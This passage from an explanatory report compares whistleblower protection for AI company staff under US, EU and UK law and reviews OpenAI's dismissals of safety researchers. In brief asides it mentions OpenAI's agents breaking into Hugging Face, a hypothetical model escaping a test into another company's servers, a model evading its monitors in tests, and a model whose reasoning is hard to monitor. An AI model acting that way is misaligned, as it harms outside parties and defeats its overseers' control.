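One of two omissions Luskin identifies in the bill is protection for employees who report only that their company has broken its own safety rules. She cites OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024 as a case that such protection could have covered. The present bill protects employees who report a broken rule only if the breach creates a serious danger or violates federal law, and a skipped test may do neither. California's law would often help employees in that situation, and the federal bill would not displace it.

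Luskin also points out that the bill does not pay people whose information leads to a penalty, as the SEC does. She explains that Congress usually creates such rewards when it sets rules for an entire industry, which it has not done for AI. An AI regulator would also need the power to impose fines, because the rewards would be paid from them.

### Objections

Companies could fairly complain that the bill is vague. Its definition of AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and one part is circular, since it defines AI partly through "artificial systems" and artificial systems partly through AI. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but doesn't say whether a popular chatbot counts as one. Employers would also have to guess what it means to respond "appropriately" to a danger. If a safety team asks for eight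 more weeks of tests and the company allows three, each side may think it is being reasonable.

Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. Legislators can't list every dangerous thing that future models might do, and a narrow list would leave out the unexpected dangers that insiders are most likely to see first. Requiring a reasonable belief also gives judges a way to dismiss weak claims. The definition of AI is easier to fix, and tightening it would weaken whistleblowers' protections only slightly.

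The bill also overlaps with existing law. It covers any federal offence committed "during" the development of AI, so a technician who reported dangerous wiring at a data centre while a model was training there could arguably claim double back pay under it. That is an ordinary workplace safety complaint, which other federal laws already cover. Employees of listed companies would sometimes have claims under Sarbanes-Oxley as well. But the overlap is no reason to reject the whole bill, because most American workers currently have no protection when they report a lawful danger like the one our engineer found.

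The risk to secrets is more serious. A report of a security vulnerability may explain how to steal a model, and the bill would protect an employee who sent it to any law enforcement agency or any of the 535 voting members of Congress. Some of these recipients will have much weaker computer security than the company. The bill sets no rules for how they should store or share reports, whereas California's attorney general must consider trade secrets before passing a report on to another part of government. Congress could reduce the danger by naming one secure office for technical reports, which would also help employees who don't know whom to tell.

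Employees could also face legal risk for copying confidential files to report a danger. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and a company might argue that the copying was unlawful. That argument would be stronger if the danger broke no law, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover reports of such dangers. A court could well treat a company's lawsuit over the files as retaliation, but employees would be safer if the bill stated which documents they could take to the government.

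### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors often add proposals to it that might never get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors.

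The amendment was still unlikely to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 230 that senators submitted on 24 June, and notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that it had been filed but the Senate had not taken it up.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise between the two chambers, which it described as a product of the version the committee approved on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment eight days after the committee had finished, so the committee's version could not have included it. The committee's description also suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version, where it could have added the amendment.

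The whistleblower terms could still have entered the compromise by another route. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes separate acts on forests and water projects, so negotiators were willing to include matters unrelated to defence. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA* does not mention AI whistleblowers, but it is a one-page summary that omits most of the bill. The compromise probably leaves out the amendment, though neither committee's announcement is conclusive.

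### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, who sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the House, has also drafted weaker protections. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft's remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay, resemble those in the Senate bill, but the summary does not mention dangers that break no law.

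The draft would, however, require large developers under federal law to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Ignoring the framework would break federal law, so an employee who reported it would have federal protection, which is the first thing Luskin found missing from the Senate bill. The engineer who fears 20 deaths would still have no federal protection if her company had followed its framework.

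Some employees could lose protection they have now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan to suspend state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, as much of SB 53 does. If a court read the suspension to include SB 53's whistleblower terms, safety researchers in California would lose, for three years, their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. General laws would remain in force, so New York's protection for such warnings would continue.

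Many observers expected the GAAIA discussion draft to fail in committee or in the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### Other proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three further proposals for regulating the most advanced AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. It is unclear whether any of them contains whistleblower protections. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would give employees an obvious place to take a warning. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where employees could talk to them in person. Without a ban on retaliation, employees who raised concerns would still face the same risk as they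 do now.

Some narrower bills would help particular groups. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that in May the Senate passed a bill to widen the law protecting whistleblowers at defence contractors by replacing "an employee" with "a protected individual". Several AI companies work for the Department of Defense, so the change could matter to their staff if the House agrees. The Congressional Record shows that another bill reached the Senate floor that month. It would protect and reward people who report breaches of export controls, which might help an employee who learned that advanced chips were being exported illegally. A third, the Right to Override Act, would protect health workers who overrule an AI system's recommendation.

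The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

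## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom protect?

Unlike any of the main US statutes, EU and UK law sometimes protect AI company employees who take a warning to a journalist. EU protection covers warnings about breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom also protects warnings that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

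### Who and what the Whistleblower Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that all 27 European Union member states must write into national law. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work or while applying for a job, including current and former employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and suppliers' staff. Its ban on retaliation also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

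A whistleblower's report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, data protection or network security. The definition of a breach includes lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and breaches that are very likely to happen.

The Directive protects an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the Directive covered it. The second condition helps employees in a new field, because a court could hardly call an employee unreasonable for thinking that a rule applied to a particular model if lawyers disagree about whether it does.

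### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the employee within another three months what they are doing about it. The employee can also go straight to a national authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

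She can go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can do so too if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because the company might destroy the evidence.

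Koivula and Koch suggest in a guide that whistleblowers are justified in going public if the company ignores their internal report. But the Directive also requires a report to an authority, unless an exception applies.

### What happens if the company retaliates

Once an employee shows she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove it had "duly justified grounds". Under US law, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision.

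The Directive does not specify how strong the employer's proof must be. If a judge saw a 60% chance that the company would have fired a whistleblower even without her report, the whistleblower would win in California but might lose in an EU country whose courts accept the more probable explanation.

The Directive also protects her from lawsuits over confidentiality and trade secrets, if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. She isn't liable for how she obtained it either, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. An employee who published a company's whole training method to prove that it had skipped one test would probably lose this protection.

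### How the ban on waivers would affect OpenAI's exit agreement

Article 24 of the Directive prevents an employer from removing these rights through "any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment", including an agreement to take future disputes to arbitration.

Suppose an employee in Dublin had signed OpenAI's old General Release and later reported a breach to the authorities. OpenAI could not have enforced the non-disparagement clause against her report or held her to the waiver of her retaliation claims. Cancelling her vested units because of the report would have been retaliation, since the Directive lists financial penalties and financial loss as forms of it. Excluding her from a tender offer would probably have counted too, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it excluded her. Member states must also penalise companies that hinder reports or bring vexatious lawsuits against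 whistleblowers.

But the Directive would not have voided the whole clause. Kokotajlo wanted to say that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, which is an opinion about the company, not information about a breach. Whether a company can ban such criticism depends on each country's contract and employment law.

### Article 87 and the change on 2 August 2026

A single sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, told employees that until 2 August 2026 they would have no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that employees could be protected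 before that date only if the breach also fell into a field that the Directive already covered. AIWI argued that the whole Act fell into such a field because it is a product safety law. This dispute no longer matters for new reports.

On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots and AI agents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

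These duties make it much easier to report a danger, because an employee who says that her company has not dealt with a risk as the law requires is reporting a breach. Koivula and Koch give the example of a powerful model with inadequate cybersecurity. An employee would have a harder case if the company had assessed the danger carefully and then accepted a risk that she considered too high.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not change Article 87.

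Unreleased models are a bigger problem. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether an employee could report a risk that came only from a company's internal use of a model. Yet the insiders who spoke to Mills in November 2026 were most worried about unreleased models.

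If such a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, an employee could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. Her employer could reply that an accident is not a real-world test. She might still be protected if her reading of the law was reasonable, but she would risk her job by relying on it.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can send a report and supporting documents in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish. The office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three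 months, or six in exceptional cases.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source, but it acknowledges that it can't verify how well these safeguards work in practice. The public has a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*.

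The EU now has a fairly clear answer to Saunders's complaint that employees don't know whom in government to tell. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the July 2026 regulation also made it solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. An employee worried about a chatbot can therefore report both it and the underlying model to the AI Office.

The Directive gives people the same protection whether they report to a national authority or an EU body, so an employee has little reason to avoid the AI Office if her country has implemented the Directive properly. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected national authorities to offer stronger protection than EU bodies.

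It's less clear what the office will do with a report. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with the company. Suppose a researcher reports a dangerous model and hears after three months that the office is still talking to her employer. She then has to decide whether those talks count as "appropriate action". If she goes to a newspaper and a court later decides that they did, she could lose her protection unless one of the exceptions covers her.

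### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for these models. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models and asks them to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, is telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, such as by publishing it online. Another, noted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is letting staff challenge decisions internally.

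The code's examples of a healthy culture also include not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about large-scale risks from the company's models. This goes further than the Directive, because such a risk need not involve a breach of the law. But because these are only examples, it would be hard to show that a company had broken its commitment by ignoring one of them. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025 but told the Future of Life Institute later that year that its whistleblowing policy was private. Meta refused to sign the code.

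### Uneven national laws

A directive binds governments, not private companies, so an employee who sues her employer has to rely on her own country's whistleblower law. If that law falls short of the Directive, she usually can't enforce the Directive against the company.

EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reported in April that all 27 member states had passed laws to implement the directive, but that none could yet be considered fully compliant. The Commission had pursued governments for missing the deadline, and courts had imposed large fines, but the Commission had not yet acted against governments whose laws were inadequate.

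Some of the faults in member states' laws would matter a great deal to AI staff. According to Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, member states have restricted who and what their laws cover, limited the freedom to go directly to an authority, and made protection depend on the whistleblower's motive. The motive requirement contradicts the Directive, and a company could use it against a researcher who had campaigned for stricter AI rules or was about to join a competitor, even if everything she reported was true.

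Employees also need an authority ready to receive their reports. Koivula and Koch found in 2025 that Ireland had not yet designated one for AI, although OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their European headquarters in Dublin. The AI Office's reporting tool partly makes up for this.

### Staff employed outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). EU protection for the company's employees does not extend as far. AIWI explains that an engineer in California can use the AI Office's tool but gets no EU protection against retaliation. She would have to rely on anonymity.

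Koivula and Koch write that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. They say it would cover someone working in San Francisco under an Irish contract or in Paris under a Californian one. Most safety researchers at the leading American companies probably fit neither description. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and the United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive.

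### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which amended the UK's main employment rights statute, protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is a likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger does not have to involve a broken law or a minimum number of victims, and it can be abroad, so a researcher in London could report a risk to people in Texas.

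The word "likely" could be a problem for whistleblowers. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a possible future breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. For safety risks, though, the worker has to believe that someone is likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be hurt. A model with a 5% chance of helping someone kill hundreds of people arguably already endangers them.

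A UK whistleblower must also disclose enough specific facts to show the problem, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018). Telling a manager that a model is unsafe would probably not be enough, but telling him that it evaded its monitors in 4 of 50 tests probably would be.

The test gets stricter the further the information goes from the employer. A worker who tells her employer only has to meet the basic conditions. If she goes to a "prescribed person", an official recipient on a government list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that recipient's responsibilities.

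A UK worker who goes to a newspaper is protected only if she isn't acting for personal gain and her decision is reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. That last requirement doesn't apply if the problem is exceptionally serious.

Any contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A London employee who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement could therefore still have told the company or a suitable regulator that a model endangered people and, in some circumstances, could have told the press. As in the EU, the ban on ordinary criticism might still have been enforceable.

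Her equity would have been less secure. The Act prohibits retaliation by the employer, but OpenAI's staff held their units through separate companies, so OpenAI might have argued that her employer had not cancelled anything. A tribunal might well have rejected that argument if her employer had ordered the cancellation.

### Weaknesses for AI staff in Britain

The government's list of prescribed persons includes regulators for data protection, financial services and workplace safety, but it does not appear to include a dedicated AI regulator. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the technical knowledge to assess a warning but is not a regulator. If the institute is not on the list, an employee who contacts it has to meet much the same conditions as one who contacts a newspaper, though a tribunal would probably consider the institute a more reasonable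 choice.

She could try the Health and Safety Executive, whose responsibilities include dangers to the public from work activities. It has far more experience with factories and building sites than with AI models. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that another listed recipient covers.

The Act covers fewer people than the EU Directive. It protects employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not people who are genuinely self-employed or most job applicants. Companies have no general duty to set up an internal reporting channel.

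A dismissed employee with less than two years' service normally has to prove that her report was the main reason for the dismissal. This is a serious disadvantage at AI companies, where many employees joined recently. If she proves this, her compensation is uncapped. She can also ask a tribunal, within seven days of the dismissal, to order that her pay continue until the hearing.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 has expressly protected disclosures about sexual harassment since April 2026, and a further provision would void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. Neither helps an employee who is worried about an AI model's safety. She may benefit more from the change to ordinary unfair dismissal claims, which will require only six months' service from January 2027. If an employee qualifies to claim, the employer must prove why it dismissed them.

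In June 2025 the UK government also added recipients for reports about breaches of trade and financial sanctions. It did so by order, without a new act of Parliament, and could add a recipient for reports about AI in the same way.

### The two systems compared

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Danger without illegality | Not protected as such, but failing to address a large-scale risk can breach the AI Act | Protected if somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered |
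| Permitted recipients | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office, in any order; the public under certain conditions | The employer; listed officials for matters within their responsibilities; others, including the press, under stricter conditions |
| Silencing contracts | Cannot waive the right to report or go public under the Directive | Void to the extent that they prevent a protected disclosure |

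The engineer who fears that a new model could help someone kill 20 people with a chemical weapon would be protected in London if she told her manager, whether or not the company had released the model. In Dublin, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had failed in its legal duty to deal with that risk. She could probably show this for a released model, but perhaps not for one still in testing. If her manager in Dublin ignored her, she could take her test results to specialists at the AI Office. In London, she would have to find a listed official whose responsibilities covered the danger, or show that it was reasonable to go to someone else.

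## What happened to employees who raised concerns?

Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least five people who had warned about safety or security, each time giving a reason other than the warning. In the best documented case, it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had told people outside the company. US law would probably not have protected those conversations, even if they were the real reason for the dismissals.

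### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team run by Sutskever and Leike, in April 2024. According to thezvi's summary of his account, he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo about the company's security. Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast that OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing the memo with board members, then dismissed him for leaking a document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive parts before sending it, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it fired him rather than just warning him.

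OpenAI had not replied when thezvi wrote about Aschenbrenner's case that June. In July a spokeswoman told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

Both sides seem to accept that he sent a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether he would have kept his job if he hadn't written the memo. California's general whistleblower law would have protected the memo only if he reasonably believed the weak security was illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably have covered it, because that bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

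### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to "adult mode", a plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objection, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

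The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. An executive who reviews risky products may object to one about once a month, in which case any dismissal will come within weeks of an objection. It would be more useful to know when the male employee complained, who investigated, and whether the investigators knew about her objection. Companies normally keep such details private, and they have a legal duty to deal with discrimination, so outsiders can't tell whether the accusation was sound or a pretext.

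She might have had no whistleblower claim even if OpenAI had openly dismissed her for objecting. California's general law would have applied only if she reasonably believed that adult mode would break a law, such as one protecting children. SB 53 would not have helped, because the likely harms did not include a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

### The October 2026 dismissals

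The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its audit of the incident.

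OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), it also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish details. The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
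|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had opened an executive's email | She opened it by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | The break-in investigation, and a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |

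Wang said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not finish removing it. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason only verbally, in a meeting with the head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. It was addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about whether people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. The site had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They also urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to host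 outside auditors.

In a carefully worded denial quoted by Koch and his co-authors, the researchers wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Korbak could hardly have helped METR audit the break-in without telling it things the public didn't know, so the dispute is over how much his job allowed him to share. METR published its report in late August, about a month before the dismissals. OpenAI might argue that his permission ended once the report was out, and Korbak might answer that auditors often have further questions.

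OpenAI replied on 9 October. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing employees for raising concerns, and it praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

The three had been openly criticising AI development for weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post from 10 September in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI can point out that it tolerated these posts, which suggests that it did not object to public criticism. But it dismissed all three within about three weeks, and a company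 that wanted to punish critics would have good reason to look for another justification.

### The Signal chats

Press reports later in October suggested that OpenAI had been looking for evidence of a leak. The company suspected that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The expert appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with him were set to delete themselves.

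OpenAI had grounds to worry about leaks. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and a leading model's design is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Giving it to an outsider without permission would have been serious, even if the employee had good intentions.

But self-deleting messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people who work on security use them routinely. Suppose OpenAI initially put the chance that a particular researcher was leaking at 20%, and that 80% of leakers and 50% of innocent researchers use self-deleting messages. Learning that the researcher used them would raise that chance only to about 29%. Their use would matter more if OpenAI had a rule against discussing work in chats that leave no record, because doing so would then be a breach regardless of what the messages contained.

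The missing messages also make it hard for OpenAI to show what the three told Greenblatt, and for the three to show that it was harmless. Greenblatt could describe the conversations, but OpenAI might say he had a reason to protect his friends and himself.

California generally forbids employers to demand access to workers' personal messages, but makes an exception for messages reasonably believed to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct, so OpenAI may have been entitled to ask for them. Such searches could still frighten other staff, because anyone talking to a regulator or lawyer is probably using the same phone to do it.

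OpenAI's policy distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, but the two may be hard to separate in a case like this one. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI's own documents describe Astra as harder to monitor than earlier models. If a secret training method caused this, a researcher could not fully explain the danger to an outside expert without revealing the method.

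### Is an evaluator a permitted recipient?

A conversation with METR or Greenblatt is probably not a protected disclosure under California law. Neither SB 53 nor the state's general whistleblower law lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, and an evaluator has no authority over the employee. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover disclosures to evaluators either.

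METR has a better claim to count as a recipient than Greenblatt does. Under the federal bill, Korbak could argue that METR was working for OpenAI during the audit. Their contract would be important evidence, particularly if it named Korbak as a contact and specified what information METR could see. Greenblatt would qualify only if OpenAI had engaged him or Redwood for similar work.

British law handles this more sensibly. If an employer has authorised a procedure for telling an outsider about a problem, the law treats a worker who follows it as having told the employer. A London researcher whose company had told him to report problems to METR would qualify for protection as easily as if he had gone to his manager.

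US legislators could copy that rule or add evaluators to the list of permitted recipients. Companies might then hire fewer evaluators, since each one would give staff another protected place to take complaints. Evaluators may also have weaker security than a regulator, or employ people who later work for a competitor. A narrow rule would reduce these problems. It could protect an employee only when her company has hired the evaluator, the information concerns the subject of the evaluation, and the evaluator has promised to keep it confidential.

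Without such a rule, an evaluator's best sources inside the company take a risk by helping. Altman had said on 12 September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. But an evaluator with full access still needs employees to explain what it is looking at, and they may answer cautiously if they could be fired over a conversation that management later decides went too far.

### What each side would have to prove

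OpenAI is a private company, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would probably not cover the three. The Dodd-Frank Act would cover them only if they had reported a securities violation to the SEC. Their best claims would be under California law.

Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53, because they investigated a serious incident and worked on controlling dangerous models. Wang's case is less certain, since a programme manager on a safety team might organise other people's work without being responsible for assessing risk.

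Each of them would first have to identify a protected report made before the dismissal. The letter of 8 October came too late to have caused the dismissals. Balesni may have the best chance of identifying such a report, since he says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board on the commitment to keep AI reasoning readable. If he told them that a model's hidden reasoning created a specific danger of catastrophe, that was a protected report, but only arguing that a joint commitment would be good policy probably wasn't.

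California might not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, but it would protect any complaint he made to his managers that OpenAI was withholding information from METR that it had promised in its published framework to share. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish, so he would have been reporting a possible violation of the law.

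Next, they would have to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, and their own accounts make that somewhat harder. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to METR, and Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to safety organisations. If those conversations were the only reason, OpenAI could admit it and still win, because California law doesn't seem to protect them. So the researchers would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI was also reacting to what they had said inside the company.

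Inconsistent explanations would help the dismissed employees, because courts often treat them as a sign that an employer is hiding its motive. OpenAI told Forlini that the dismissals followed a pattern of misconduct and did not link them to METR, but Korbak says METR was the reason he heard in the meeting. Nobody gave Korbak that reason in writing, however, so the head of safety could remember the meeting differently.

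If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It would have to produce the rules they broke, show that they knew them, and explain how it treated others who broke them. If OpenAI had only warned ten other employees for using self-deleting messages for work, a court would want to know why these three lost their jobs. The court would compare Wang with others who had opened an email by mistake and promptly reported it.

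### What has happened since

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of people they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They also asked eleven sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't legally compel a reply; a committee would have to issue a subpoena.

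The researchers had written that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI addressed this fear, at least on paper, by saying that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. It did not say what employees would be free to tell those assessors, which matters most to anyone who takes over Korbak's job.

There is no public sign that the three have sued. They may have made a claim in private arbitration, which SB 53 allows and which might never appear in court records. They may also have settled, or decided that a long dispute with a very rich company was not worth it.

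The three could also take what they know to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, though it can't give them their jobs back. The Straits Times reports that the FTC had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September. A former employee is much safer talking to an FTC investigator than to an evaluator, provided that the information suggests a violation of law.

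### Resigning in order to speak

Other employees resigned before speaking out. Saunders (2024) told the Senate he resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted a long warning on X. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

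Anthropic did not threaten Coxon in its public reply. Its spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The lack of a threat is consistent with Anthropic's 2024 statement that it had stopped using non-disparagement clauses by default.

One resignation is weak evidence about exit terms, because someone who speaks out may be free to do so or may be willing to accept the penalty. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, publicly criticised OpenAI when its terms were at their harshest and he expected to lose his equity. There would be stronger evidence that former employees are free to speak if many of them did, including some with a lot to lose.

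Gold and colleagues report that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to regulate AI and slow it down. Only thirteen people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier, six of them anonymously. The two letters asked for different things, and the 2026 signatories were partly protected by their numbers, since no company could easily dismiss so many people. Even so, it seems to have become much easier for employees to say in public that the technology is dangerous.

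Current employees have also spoken out individually. Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan for AI that people could not control. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at under 10%. He soon added that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its risk report but considered present models unlikely to gain that kind of power. There is no evidence on whether anyone at Anthropic asked him to add this.

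Neither man appears to have revealed a secret. Coxon gave his opinion of where the industry was heading, and Gold and colleagues note that his warnings were not new. Their freedom to speak suggests that the ban on criticism has weakened, but we can infer little from it about whether an employee could publish internal information such as a failed safety test. OpenAI says the October dismissals concerned information of that kind.

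Resigning also harms people other than the employee who leaves. A researcher who resigns gives up her unvested equity and loses access to the company's models, so her knowledge becomes less useful as newer models replace the ones she knew. She can no longer delay a launch or help evaluators interpret their results. If employees can speak safely only after leaving, the public hears from people whose information is increasingly out of date, and the company loses the employees most likely to object.

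### The cases nobody hears about

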